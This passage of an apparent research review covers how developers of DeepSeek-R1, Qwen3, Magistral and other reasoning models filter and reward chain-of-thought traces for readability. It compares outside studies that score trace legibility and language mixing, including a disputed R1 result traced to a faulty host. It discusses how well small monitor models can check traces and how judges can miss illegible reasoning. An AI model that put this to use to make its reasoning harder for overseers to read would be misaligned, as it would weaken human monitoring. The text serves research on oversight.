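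In the last stage, the developers produced R1 by running reinforcement learning on Dev3 with a mixture of prompts. They used rules to reward answers to reasoning problems, and reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences, to score responses to general requests for helpfulness and harmlessness. They had seen scores from the helpfulness model keep rising during training while performance on programming contests fell. They say they ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps on tasks without a reliable reward.

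*DeepSeek-R1* lists as a limitation that R1 may reason and even answer in English when the question is in neither Chinese nor English. Every question in the reinforcement learning data was in one of those two languages, so the language reward never targeted a third. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 also still wrote nonsense sometimes, when it failed to handle a very long input or its own trace.

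The clean-up took little compute. Creating the supervised datasets took about 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1. These figures exclude the annotators' time.

### Did readable traces cost accuracy?

DeepSeek-AI published scores for every stage. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on a single attempt for three of the benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has difficult multiple-choice science questions, and CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad.

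| Model | How it was made | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | CNMO 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model, reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 88.1 |
| Dev1 | Base model, cold start | 59.0 | 66.1 | 58.0 |
| Dev2 | Dev1, reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 70.7 | 73.9 |
| Dev3 | Base model, 800,000 filtered examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 77.3 |
| R1 | Dev3, reinforcement learning on mixed prompts | 79.8 | 71.5 | 78.8 |

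The score differences between the first and last rows may not be due to readability, because R1-Zero and R1 differ in much more than how readable their traces are. R1 scored 4.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond and 9.3 lower on CNMO, and slightly higher on AIME. But it was also trained on 200,000 examples unrelated to hard reasoning, and its last training stage rewarded it for being helpful and harmless. Any of that could have lowered its CNMO score. R1 also scored higher on other benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it solved 65.9%, compared with 50.0% for R1-Zero.

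The large drop from R1-Zero to Dev1 is also a poor measure. Dev1 was trained on a few thousand examples with no reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero had finished a long run of it. DeepSeek-AI attributes the drop to the small size of the cold-start set. A fairer baseline is the 15.6% that R1-Zero scored on AIME at the start of its training. Training on a few thousand readable traces raised the base model from that score to 59.0%.

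Dev2 then went through reinforcement learning similar to R1-Zero's but still scored lower than R1-Zero on all three benchmarks. This is probably the closest the table comes to showing how much making the reasoning readable lowers performance. However, Dev2 had a different starting point and an extra reward, so the gap could come from the editing of the traces, the language reward, or differences in training length or data.

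The step from Dev2 to Dev3 is more encouraging for cleaning up traces. Dev3 learned from Dev2's text after the developers had removed the mixed-language traces, and it scored slightly higher than Dev2 on every benchmark in the table. Removing those traces might have lowered the scores if they had contained reasoning that the clean ones lacked. But the developers had also removed all the wrong answers, which would raise a student's accuracy regardless of style. Separating the two effects would have required another student trained on all the correct traces, including the mixed-language ones.

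The reported gap between R1-Zero and R1 on AIME depends on the version of the paper. R1 scores 79.8% in both, but R1-Zero scores 71.0% in the preprint and 77.9% in the current version. The gain that came with the clean-up is therefore 8.8 points in the preprint's figures and 1.9 in the current ones.

The table has no readability scores because DeepSeek-AI published none for any of the five models. Its tests of general helpfulness don't measure how readable the reasoning is. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers, the score rose from 24.7% for R1-Zero to 87.6% for R1. But the developers showed the judge only the final summary that follows the reasoning trace, to keep long outputs from gaining an advantage. R1-Zero could therefore have scored just as badly with perfectly readable reasoning.

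A direct test would train one copy of a base model on R1-Zero's raw correct traces and another on edited versions of the same traces. Both copies would then go through the same reinforcement learning, and the developers would measure accuracy and readability throughout. *DeepSeek-R1* reports no such experiment. The language reward is the only readability intervention it tests while holding the rest of the training fixed.

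### The distilled models

DeepSeek-AI used the same 800,000 examples to train six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Four started from Alibaba's Qwen models and two from Meta's Llama models. The developers fine-tuned each for two or three epochs and did no reinforcement learning on them. They say it could have improved the models substantially, but they left that to other researchers, some of whom have since tried it.

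The name "R1-distilled" is slightly misleading. DeepSeek-AI describes the examples as generated with DeepSeek-R1, but its account of the dataset shows that the reasoning traces came from Dev2, before the final R1 existed, and most of the rest came from DeepSeek-V3's data. The small models were trained on the same text as Dev3, and R1 is Dev3 after one more round of reinforcement learning. When outside researchers compare the readability of R1 with that of its distilled models, they are therefore also comparing a model that had that last round with models that didn't.

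Distillation passed on ability very well. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-AI also trained a base model of the same size with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no distillation. This model, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, scored 47.0%. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The two 32-billion-parameter models could also have been used to compare writing style. They started from the same kind of base model, but one learned from filtered traces while the other developed its own way of writing under outcome rewards. If the first mixed languages much less than the second, that would suggest that filtered distillation can pass on a teacher's ability without most of its language mixing. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two only on accuracy. It reports no readability or language-consistency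 scores for any of the six students as released, and it examines the language of a distilled model's traces only in the experiment where one student was trained further with reinforcement learning and began to mix languages again.

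## How other open reasoning models combined supervised data and reinforcement

DeepSeek-AI removed mixed-language traces from R1's supervised data and also rewarded the model for staying in one language. Other developers made different choices, and one company trained its main reasoning model without supervised traces.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models, the largest of which had supervised stages before and after reinforcement learning. *Magistral* (2025) covers two models from the French company Mistral. Magistral Medium learned to reason without supervised traces, and Magistral Small then learned from Medium's output. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters that relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning.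 *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the training pipeline of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) covers models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

In the table, RL stands for reinforcement learning and DPO for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

| Model | Order of training | Who wrote the reasoning traces | Filters and rewards that act on the trace | What the developers report about readability |
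|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, two largest models | SFT on traces; reasoning RL; SFT with and without traces; general RL | QwQ-32B, then the model itself | First SFT stage drops repetition, guesswork, language mixing and shifts of style | Benchmarks score answers only |
| Magistral Medium | RL on an instruction-tuned model | No supervised traces | Rewards for format and for the user's language; penalty near the length limit | Frequent mixing in early runs without the language reward, "minimal" with it; no rates |
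| Magistral Small | SFT on traces; RL | Magistral Medium | SFT drops wrong answers and short traces from early in training | Accuracy only |
| Kimi k1.5 | General SFT; SFT on traces; RL | A model, through prompt engineering | SFT keeps verified reasoning; RL rewards short responses and can penalise repetition | More "logically coherent" responses after SFT; no figures |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | SFT on traces; RL on mathematics | OpenAI's o3-mini | RL penalises repetition, excess length and bad format | Traces recite safety guidelines given to the teacher |
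| Olmo 3 Think | SFT on traces; DPO; RL | Mostly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | SFT drops incomplete traces, among other filters | Evaluation removes the trace before scoring |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | SFT on traces; RL; online DPO | Not named | SFT drops bad formatting, repetition and language switching | Smallest model looped after SFT |

The Qwen team and Mistral both filter traces for repetition and language switching, which suggests that these faults are not rare in model-written traces. These reports are good evidence of what developers do, but much weaker evidence that the filters work. Qwen3 and Magistral, for example, differ in their starting models, training problems, rewards and length of training, so nobody could attribute a difference in readability to the supervised data alone.

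Some of the reports include experiments that change one thing at a time, but nearly all of these measure accuracy. The Olmo team removes the reasoning trace from every response before scoring, so a model that wrote gibberish before a correct answer would do as well on its benchmarks as one that reasoned in plain English.

### Who wrote the reasoning

For Qwen3's cold start, the team used QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, to generate several responses to each problem. Human annotators judged the accuracy of these responses only for problems where QwQ-32B kept failing.

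QwQ-32B also wrote most of the supervised data for Olmo 3 Think. Going by the counts in *Olmo 3*, it supplied the traces for about 78% of the 2.27 million supervised examples used for the 7-billion-parameter version, and DeepSeek-R1 supplied about 12%. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), QwQ-32B had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. Jose used this model to test whether illegible text contributes to answers. Two other model families were trained on its traces, so they could have learned any odd patterns that the filters missed.

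Moonshot paid annotators to write a seed dataset for question answering, writing and text processing, and then to rank and polish the responses of a model trained on it. For mathematics and code it used rejection sampling instead, because automatic checks were more accurate and efficient there than human judgement. It then used prompt engineering to get a small set of long reasoning traces that showed planning, checking, reflection and exploration of alternatives.

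Microsoft used o3-mini to generate all of the more than 1.4 million responses in its fine-tuning data. OpenAI normally hides o3-mini's private reasoning from users. If the traces in the data were explanations written for a reader, they probably contained fewer of o3-mini's odd habits than its private reasoning would have.

Two small curated datasets, s1 and LIMO, appeared in early 2025. Their creators argued that about a thousand well-chosen examples are enough to teach a capable model to reason at length. *Olmo 3* notes that s1 used SFT alone. Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google model, wrote the 1,000 traces in s1. LIMO may contain some human reasoning, because its creators seem to have picked the best examples from official solutions, expert-written solutions and the output of models such as DeepSeek-R1. It is unclear how many of its 817 examples are human work.

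None of the reasoning traces used to train the models in the table are identifiably human-written. The data for Phi-4-reasoning and Olmo 3 alone includes more than 3.4 million model-written examples. People wrote many of the problems and reference answers, and they checked some of the output. Even the traces that DeepSeek-AI's annotators rewrote for R1 began as model output. "Curated" reasoning in these pipelines nearly always means reasoning that developers selected from a model's output, so the pipelines can't show whether human-written reasoning would correct a model's style.

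A base model may also have seen other models' traces before any fine-tuning. The Olmo team mixes thinking traces and instruction data into midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on selected text. In a test that held the total amount of text constant, adding this material raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Even if reinforcement learning started from such a base with no cold start, the model would already have been trained on some reasoning traces. This makes it harder to attribute the style of a model like R1-Zero to its rewards alone.

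### What the filters keep

Qwen3's cold-start filter is the most detailed of those in the table. It discards responses with wrong answers, heavy repetition, obvious guessing, or "inappropriate language mixing or stylistic shifts". It also removes traces that are inconsistent with their summaries, which has more to do with faithfulness than readability. The team kept the cold start small to leave room for better ways of reasoning to emerge during reinforcement learning.

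After reasoning reinforcement learning, Qwen3 went through a supervised stage that used reasoning traces the model had generated. The team produced these traces by rejection sampling on the cold-start problems, to protect the model's performance while teaching it to answer with or without a trace. If the team filtered only for correct answers, this stage would have done little to correct any odd style the model had already developed.

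Qwen3's reasoning may not have needed much correction for readability, because its reinforcement learning was short. The largest model trained for only 170 steps of reasoning reinforcement learning, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. It used 3,995 problems, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. The comparison of steps is rough because Qwen3 used large batches, so each step covered a lot of text. Even so, 170 steps gives the model's writing style less time to drift.

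Mistral's selection of traces for Magistral Small may have favoured a style that had drifted during reinforcement learning. Mistral took correct traces from Magistral Medium's reinforcement learning run but left out those from the early steps because they were short. The remaining traces came from later in the run, when the rewards had more time to change the wording. Mistral also added traces from Medium on a wide range of other prompts and filtered those further.

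A filter can even make a quirk more common. One way Moonshot taught a model to respond more briefly was to sample eight responses to a question and fine-tune on the shortest correct one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of a model's responses use private shorthand, that all eight responses are correct, and that the ones in shorthand are always the shortest. The chance that at least one of the eight uses shorthand is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so about 83% of the training examples would use it. If only 2% of the model's responses used shorthand, the share would still rise to 15%.

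Moonshot also tried methods that don't select text in this way, such as averaging the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-reasoning one. Its best short-response score on AIME 2024 was 60.8%, compared with 77.5% for the full model. We can't tell from these scores whether the shorter responses leave out unnecessary steps or just the words that make the steps easy to follow.

### Rewards that act on the wording

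Mistral used a reward to keep reasoning readable, where other developers used a cold start. In preliminary runs without language constraints, it often saw outputs that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, which it describes as coherent but undesirable for users. The reasoning was apparently intact, and a reader who knew all three languages might have followed it.

To make the model reason and answer in the user's language, Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages. It then removed formulas and code from the problem, the trace and the answer, and ran a language classifier on each. If all three were in the same language, the model received an extra reward of 0.1, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer. Mistral reports that this left little language mixing and didn't hurt performance on reasoning tasks. The model could also reason in languages outside the training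 set.

Mistral's reward is coarser than DeepSeek-AI's word count. A classifier assigns one label to the whole trace, and a few Chinese words among several thousand English ones probably wouldn't change it. The reward should therefore be better at preventing a complete switch of language than at removing stray words.

Mistral's training also pushed less strongly against mixing languages than DeepSeek-AI's. Suppose 16 attempts at a problem are all correct and one fails the language check. DeepSeek-AI divides that attempt's difference from the group's average reward by the standard deviation within the group, which would give it a score of −3.9. Mistral divides by the standard deviation across a much larger batch, where most of the variation comes from right and wrong answers. If that standard deviation is 0.4, the attempt scores only −0.23. Mistral had also dropped the KL penalty, because the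 model moved far from its starting point even with one. If this weaker push was enough to limit language mixing, the mixing probably wasn't helping accuracy much.

This is still weaker evidence than DeepSeek-AI's experiment with and without a language reward, because Mistral also used the system prompt to tell the model to write its thoughts in the user's language. The prompt, the translated problems and the reward may all have contributed. Mistral also told the model in the prompt to be "as casual and as long as you want", which made its attempts more varied. The prompt was the main place where the developers could describe the style they wanted, since the pipeline had no example traces.

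Magistral Medium scored lower on translated versions of AIME 2024, where it had to reason in the language of the question. Its scores ranged from 63.7% (Chinese) to 69.3% (Spanish), compared with 73.6% in English. *Magistral* mentions the language constraint as a possible cause, but also notes that the model before reinforcement learning showed a similar drop. To tell whether the constraint contributed, Mistral would have needed to give the same translated questions to a copy trained without the language reward.

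Other rewards change the wording indirectly. When Kimi k1.5's responses grew longer during training, Moonshot added a reward for brevity. For a correct response it is

0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

where "shortest" and "longest" refer to all the responses to the same problem. If these are 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, a correct response earns 0.5 at 2,000 tokens, nothing at 6,000, and −0.5 at 10,000. A wrong response can lose points for length but can't gain any for being short. The reward doesn't distinguish between cutting a pointless detour and cutting the connecting words. Rewarding short traces produced a telegraphic style in the compression experiment described earlier, and this reward could have the same effect.

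Microsoft instead penalised repetition when it gave Phi-4-reasoning a short round of reinforcement learning to produce Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The penalty depends on five-word phrases that occur more than five times in a response. In a 10,000-word trace, using one such phrase 40 times would lower the total reward by about 0.0015, and repeating a single phrase for half the trace would lower it by about 0.04. A correct answer of acceptable length scores about 0.62. The penalty therefore discourages loops but has little effect on verbal tics, and a single out-of-place word like "marinade" wouldn't trigger it unless it kept appearing in the same phrase.

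That round raised the AIME score by more than 10 percentage points, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus uses about 1.5 times as many tokens as Phi-4-reasoning. But the round lasted only 90 steps, after which further training brought no gains, so most of what Phi-4-reasoning-plus writes must still reflect the SFT on o3-mini's text.

### What students picked up from their examples

Phi-4-reasoning is also the clearest case in these reports of SFT passing on a habit by accident. To create safety examples, the developers gave o3-mini detailed guidelines along with each question. They then removed the guidelines from the prompts before fine-tuning, so that the student would learn to follow them without seeing them. The student still tends to recite versions of the guidelines in its traces. Each sentence may be readable, but someone checking the trace would find rules that weren't in the prompt. Abdin and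 colleagues don't report how often this happens, and they describe its effect on safety as an open research topic.

Students seem to learn the surface features of a trace before they learn to reason well. Abdin and colleagues found that the model started using the tags around a trace very early in fine-tuning, while its accuracy kept improving throughout. If models learn style as quickly as they learn these tags, a small cold start could be enough to set it, and a small set of badly written traces could make it worse just as quickly.

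The Olmo team ran a similar but better controlled test. It gave base models extra training on chat examples, with or without the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The models had never seen these tokens in pretraining. Models trained with the tokens kept writing them in their answers, and their score on GSM8K fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. Models trained on the same layout in ordinary text scored 46.02.

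This is good evidence that supervised training copies meaningless features of the text, because the team changed little else. It is also an extreme case, because the special tokens appear in every example, whereas a teacher's quirks appear in only some of its traces. Before training its 32-billion-parameter model, the Olmo team also removed responses in which a model identified itself as something other than Olmo, so that the new model would not inherit that habit.

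Some faults in a student model don't come from the teacher's text. Mistral had removed excessively repetitive traces from the SFT data for Ministral 3, but the 3-billion-parameter model still became verbose and repetitive after SFT, and sometimes didn't stop generating text. Mistral then trained it to match the token probabilities of a larger model, Magistral Small 1.2, which reduced the verbosity and made the later reinforcement learning more stable. A likely explanation is that the smallest model couldn't keep a long trace on course, and the probabilities gave it more guidance at each token than finished text did. But *Ministral 3* gives no figures for the model before or after this step, and the new teacher may also have changed the style the student was learning.

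In its best experiment on combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, Mistral trained three copies of the same 24-billion-parameter model. It trained one only on Magistral Medium's reasoning traces, one only with reinforcement learning, and one with both, which became Magistral Small.

| Percentage correct | SFT only | RL only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
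| AIME 2025 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| GPQA | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (v5) | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 |

The combination did best on three of these four benchmarks. Mistral compares only the accuracy of the three copies, though they would also have been ideal for comparing style. The first learned its wording from a teacher that had never trained on anyone's reasoning traces, the second developed its own, and the third inherited a style and then went through reinforcement learning.

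Mistral found that the model's responses were far less varied after SFT, so it relaxed a limit on how much each update could raise the probability of an unlikely token. A model with less varied responses should produce new quirks less often, but relaxing the limit lets any that appear in successful attempts spread faster. Mistral also kept the sampling temperature at 1.0 because higher settings produced incoherent text, which is consistent with the temperature experiments described earlier.

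The Qwen team trained the six smaller Qwen3 models by distilling larger ones instead of using the four-stage process. The small models first trained on teacher-generated responses, then went through on-policy distillation with Qwen3-32B or the largest model as the teacher. The team found that this gave better results than the four stages with about a tenth of the computing time. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for small models that also handle images.

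The small Qwen3 text models had no reinforcement learning of their own, so any language mixing in their traces probably came from a teacher or from pretraining. The filters on the cold-start data could have limited the mixing that teachers passed on, but only if the teachers didn't start mixing again during reinforcement learning. The Qwen team could have checked for mixing when it tested its models on AIME problems in 55 languages, but it reports only the accuracy of the answers, so the evidence on how readable Qwen3's traces are comes from outside researchers.

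## Readability measured in released models

Developers publish few figures on readability, so most measurements come from outside researchers, who download a model or rent access to it, give it hard questions, and score how readable its reasoning traces are. Some have scored teacher and student models from the same family, which could show whether distillation passes on unreadable reasoning. But the scores depend heavily on the measure and, in one important case, also on which company ran the model.

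### How researchers score a trace

Researchers usually have a second language model grade reasoning traces, because few people would read thousands of long ones. Emmons and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt with their 0-to-4 scales for legibility and coverage, and graded examples. The task in these examples is to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. The trace "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but only 2 for coverage, because it skips the steps that lead to 25. Another trace describes a swim in a lake under clouds shaped like "9+16" and "25". It gets 2 on both scales, partly because a reader can't be sure that it is mathematical reasoning.

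Emmons and colleagues checked the judge by damaging good traces and grading them again. They encoded some as strings of letters and digits, rewrote others in an invented language, and swapped words for nonsensical ones while keeping the grammar. Legibility fell from nearly 100% to between 0 and 50%. The judge can detect severe damage, but this test doesn't show that it would detect milder faults. A language model may also be able to decode private shorthand that a human reader couldn't. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know all the ways traces might become illegible outside benchmarks, so their scores could be too high.

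On difficult benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% for legibility and Qwen3 235B scored 97.3%, the lowest of the five models tested. These percentages are average grades divided by the top grade of 4, which makes the differences look smaller than they are. If no trace scored below 3, these averages would mean that 3% of R1's traces and 11% of Qwen3's were imperfect. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the same calculation gives 9% and 26%. Emmons and colleagues found no trace below grade 2 with their main judge, and the usual complaints were repetitive or convoluted reasoning. R1 also sometimes switched to Chinese.

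They graded only traces that led to correct answers, because hard questions can confuse a model and they didn't want to measure its ability. This suits their aim of testing whether successful reasoning is visible, but it would miss a model whose reasoning becomes unreadable mainly when it answers incorrectly.

A different approach is to test whether a weaker model can use the trace. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* cuts each trace at many points, gives the part before each cut to a small model, and has it finish the problem. The main score, transfer utility, is the small model's average accuracy over all the cuts. The experiment covered 84,396 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. The small models were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B.

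Transfer utility measures readability only indirectly, though it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the writing. A trace full of odd words could still help a small model if it includes all the working, and a clear but brief trace could fail because it leaves out steps. Longer traces tend to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68. Adjusting for length changes the ranking of the models, though the adjusted ranking still correlates with the original at 0.73. The experiment had no human readers.

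Transfer utility has some practical value for monitoring. When Phi-3-Mini checked mathematics traces for planted errors, its warnings were more often right for models with higher transfer utility (a rank correlation of 0.90). On GPQA's science questions, no such benefit remained after adjusting for length, probably because the small monitors lacked the scientific knowledge to check those traces, however clearly they were written.

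### Fourteen models and one faulty host

Jose compared 14 models on GPQA Diamond and removed the answer choices to make the questions harder. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six versions of Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1. He grouped the distilled models with the non-reasoning ones, presumably because they had not gone through outcome-reward reinforcement learning themselves.

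GPT-4o graded the traces for legibility, giving higher scores to less legible text. Jose illustrated the scale with excerpts from R1's attempt at a question about a bromobenzene reaction. The excerpt graded 3 is condensed but understandable. The one graded 5 contains the phrase "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", where a composer's name has replaced part of a chemical term. The one graded 8 is mostly unrelated words, though it still contains the answer.

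R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30, QwQ 3.78, and the distilled models about 3.3. Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces, but the answers that followed were always legible. Illegible text was more common late in a trace and on harder questions, even after Jose adjusted for length. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text. Jose concluded that reinforcement learning was the likely cause of the illegibility.

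These scores suggested that reinforcement learning makes traces less readable and that students inherit a milder form of the problem. Jose treated Qwen3 as a separate case because it had two stages of supervised training on what he calls clean traces, one of them after reinforcement learning. That later stage used traces from Qwen3 itself, so they may not have been especially clean. Even if it improved Qwen3's readability, Qwen3 did not score higher than R1 on the scale that Emmons and colleagues used.

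The judge in one study found R1's traces almost perfectly legible, while the judge in the other found many of them close to gibberish. The forum writer nostalgebraist, who had used R1 extensively, thought that Jose's excerpts looked wrong. They resembled what he calls "token soup", a jumble of words that seem to come almost at random from the model's vocabulary. He had seen R1 produce this in both answers and traces when a company had set up the model badly.

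Jose accessed R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to competing hosting companies. Each host runs its own copy of the model with its own software and settings, so the same weights can behave differently. Jose recalled that some hosts had returned legible traces but seemed to be running quantised copies, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. He had therefore preferred hosts that weren't labelled as quantised. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, however, the paper's results came from a host called Targon, which was itself running an 8-bit copy.

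*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026) reran Jose's code on R1 with another 8-bit host, Novita, keeping the same 100 questions, prompts and judge. Jose's run had made three attempts at each question.

| R1 on GPQA Diamond without answer choices | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Standard deviation | 2.14 | 0.76 |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
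| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, and only three scored 5. The judge flagged only minor problems in those three, such as repetitive explanations and chemical notation that some readers wouldn't know.

The accuracy figures make the rerun convincing. Novita got fewer questions wrong than Targon, whereas a damaged copy that happened to write more clearly should have got more wrong. The gap was widest on questions where Targon's traces were worst, averaging 7 or more. On those questions, 78% of Targon's answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's. The official DeepSeek service would have been the best comparison, but it no longer offers R1.

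Jose replied that he found this "pretty convincing" and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have tested each host's accuracy before choosing one. But he argued that fewer correct answers alongside garbled text don't prove the text was useless, because it could help a model somewhat and still be worse than the legible reasoning the model might have written instead. Nostalgebraist agreed and said he had meant only that the garbled text was no better than legible reasoning.

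Targon's data also shows that filtering for correct answers can hide most of the worst traces. Of the 60 traces that scored 7 or higher, 42 led to incorrect answers, so Emmons and colleagues' filter would have excluded at least 70% of these 60 traces before the judge saw them.

The hosting problem also weakens comparisons between other models in the study. A fault in how R1 was run could explain why its reasoning was less readable than DeepSeek-V3's, so the contrast is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning made R1 less readable. R1-Zero's score of 4.59 is hard to check because no company now offers the model through an ordinary API. DeepSeek-AI's description of R1-Zero as poorly readable doesn't depend on an outside host, but it doesn't include a score.

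### What the judge was reacting to

Bernick (2026), in *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, had the same trouble reproducing the R1 result. She also used Novita, so her run confirms that the host's output was consistent but adds little evidence about others. Her least legible R1 trace scored 5. It is a very long attempt at an organic chemistry problem, with repeated interruptions of "But careful" and several attempts to write the molecule as a line of code. A chemist could follow it, though doing so would be tedious.

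Bernick had GPT-4o regrade Jose's original R1 traces to rule out a change in the judge, and the new scores largely matched the old ones. But when she gave the same QwQ traces and prompt to several judge models, they disagreed significantly. A gap of half a point between two models in one study may therefore be weak evidence of how a person, or even another language model, would rank them.

Bernick could reproduce the high illegibility scores only for QwQ, and her new traces may have scored even worse than Jose's. But GPT-4o penalised at least two features that don't make reasoning unintelligible. QwQ often switches to Chinese, and traces with more than 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to get a high illegibility score. Bernick had GPT-4o-mini translate a sample of the foreign passages and check them in context, and nearly all made sense. Traces with many phrases such as "wait"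 and "maybe I" also scored worse, even though a reader can follow reasoning that keeps changing direction.

Emmons and colleagues would deliberately give a Chinese passage a lower score, but a monitoring model that also knows Chinese could still read it. GPT-4o's scores combine these cases with real nonsense, so they are unsuitable for deciding why a trace is hard to read or whether supervised examples would fix it.

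This also affects the debate over whether illegible text helps QwQ to answer. If the judge marked some chunks as illegible because they contained Chinese or hesitation, Jose's truncation test, described earlier, removed ordinary reasoning. The same problem affects his near-zero correlation between legibility and correctness, which also averages over questions where legible traces did better and questions where they did worse.

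In a comment on Jose's post, Bernick reports a different test. She gave QwQ one of its complete earlier traces for a question, had it answer several times, and compared its accuracy with its usual accuracy on that question. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared when she controlled for length. Longer traces probably contain more useful work as well as more text that the judge rates as hard to read.

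### Students compared with their teachers

In Jose's original figures, the distilled models scored about one point below R1, so they seemed more readable than R1. Compared with the rerun's 2.28 for R1, they seem less readable by about the same amount. The rerun covered only R1, and Bernick regenerated traces only for R1 and QwQ. Neither comparison is sound, because the distilled models' score of 3.3 still comes from Jose's runs, and their host may or may not have had a fault of its own. A fair test would run R1 and the distilled models on the same hardware and software, and confirm that each reaches its published accuracy before comparing their traces.

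R1-0528, a later release of the teacher model R1, came third of 12 models in the transfer utility ranking, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 came 11th. Their average accuracies were similar, at 70% and 68%, and the ranking used only problems that every model had solved. The student may therefore reach the same answers while showing less of the work that a weaker reader needs. However, the student's traces were also shorter, and its training data came from models related to the original R1, not from R1-0528. Magistral Small came last, but it also wrote some of the shortest traces, and the ranking doesn't include its teacher, Magistral Medium.

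Language mixing allows a better comparison, because a program can count languages without judging the prose. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* tested R1, three of its students, and the Qwen or Llama models the students were built on. The questions were logic puzzles, in six languages, about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie.

They split each trace into lines, identified the language of each line, and calculated the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is each language's share. The entropy is zero when all the lines are in the same language and grows as the text spreads more evenly over several.

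| Model | English | Chinese | French | Arabic | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| The same size after distillation | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| The same size after distillation | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
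| The same size after distillation | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

On average, all three students mixed languages more than the models they were built on and more than R1. The paper concludes that distillation amplifies language mixing. But for English questions, the entropy was almost zero before and after distillation, and for Chinese questions it fell in one of the three pairs.

The Llama student's entropy on Arabic questions rose from 0.08 to 0.51, while R1's was 0.06, so the student doesn't seem to have learned to mix languages by copying mixed traces, which DeepSeek-AI had tried to filter out. The paper suggests that training data dominated by English and Chinese taught the students to rely on those languages, even when the question was in another. If this is right, a student can learn to mix languages even when no single trace does. For example, traces written entirely in English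 could lead it to switch to English halfway through an Arabic problem. Removing mixed traces wouldn't prevent this, but adding traces written entirely in Arabic might.

The same paper's results on school and college subjects allow a similar comparison within the Qwen3 family, though it doesn't discuss them in those terms. Qwen3-32B went through the full four-stage training, while Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B learned by distillation from larger models. On questions in 15 languages, Qwen3-32B had the lowest entropy of the three in all nine science and mathematics subjects. It averaged 0.17, compared with 0.23 for Qwen3-4B and 0.22 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The smaller models may find the questions harder, which also increases mixing, so distillation isn't the only possible cause.

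Entropy is also an imperfect measure of readability. A trace written entirely in English in response to an Arabic question scores zero, although an Arabic reader might not understand it. The measure often misses switches within a line, because the program labels such lines as unknown. The researchers also appear to have averaged the language shares over a whole dataset before calculating the entropy. In that case, a model that answered half of the French questions in pure French and half in pure English would score high without mixing languages in any single trace. The increase after distillation shows that the students' choice of language became less consistent, but not that individual traces became harder to follow.

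### Does mixing languages help?

A developer who wants to train language mixing out of a model needs to know whether the mixing contributes to accuracy. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* tests this by controlling which script three models distilled from R1 can use in their reasoning. It blocks every token from other scripts at each step of the reasoning trace, but leaves the final answer unrestricted.

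For questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, the models did much better when they had to reason in the Latin alphabet or in Chinese characters. With Hindi questions, the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44% to 115%, depending on the model. Accuracy was lowest when the model had to stay in the script of the question. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one.

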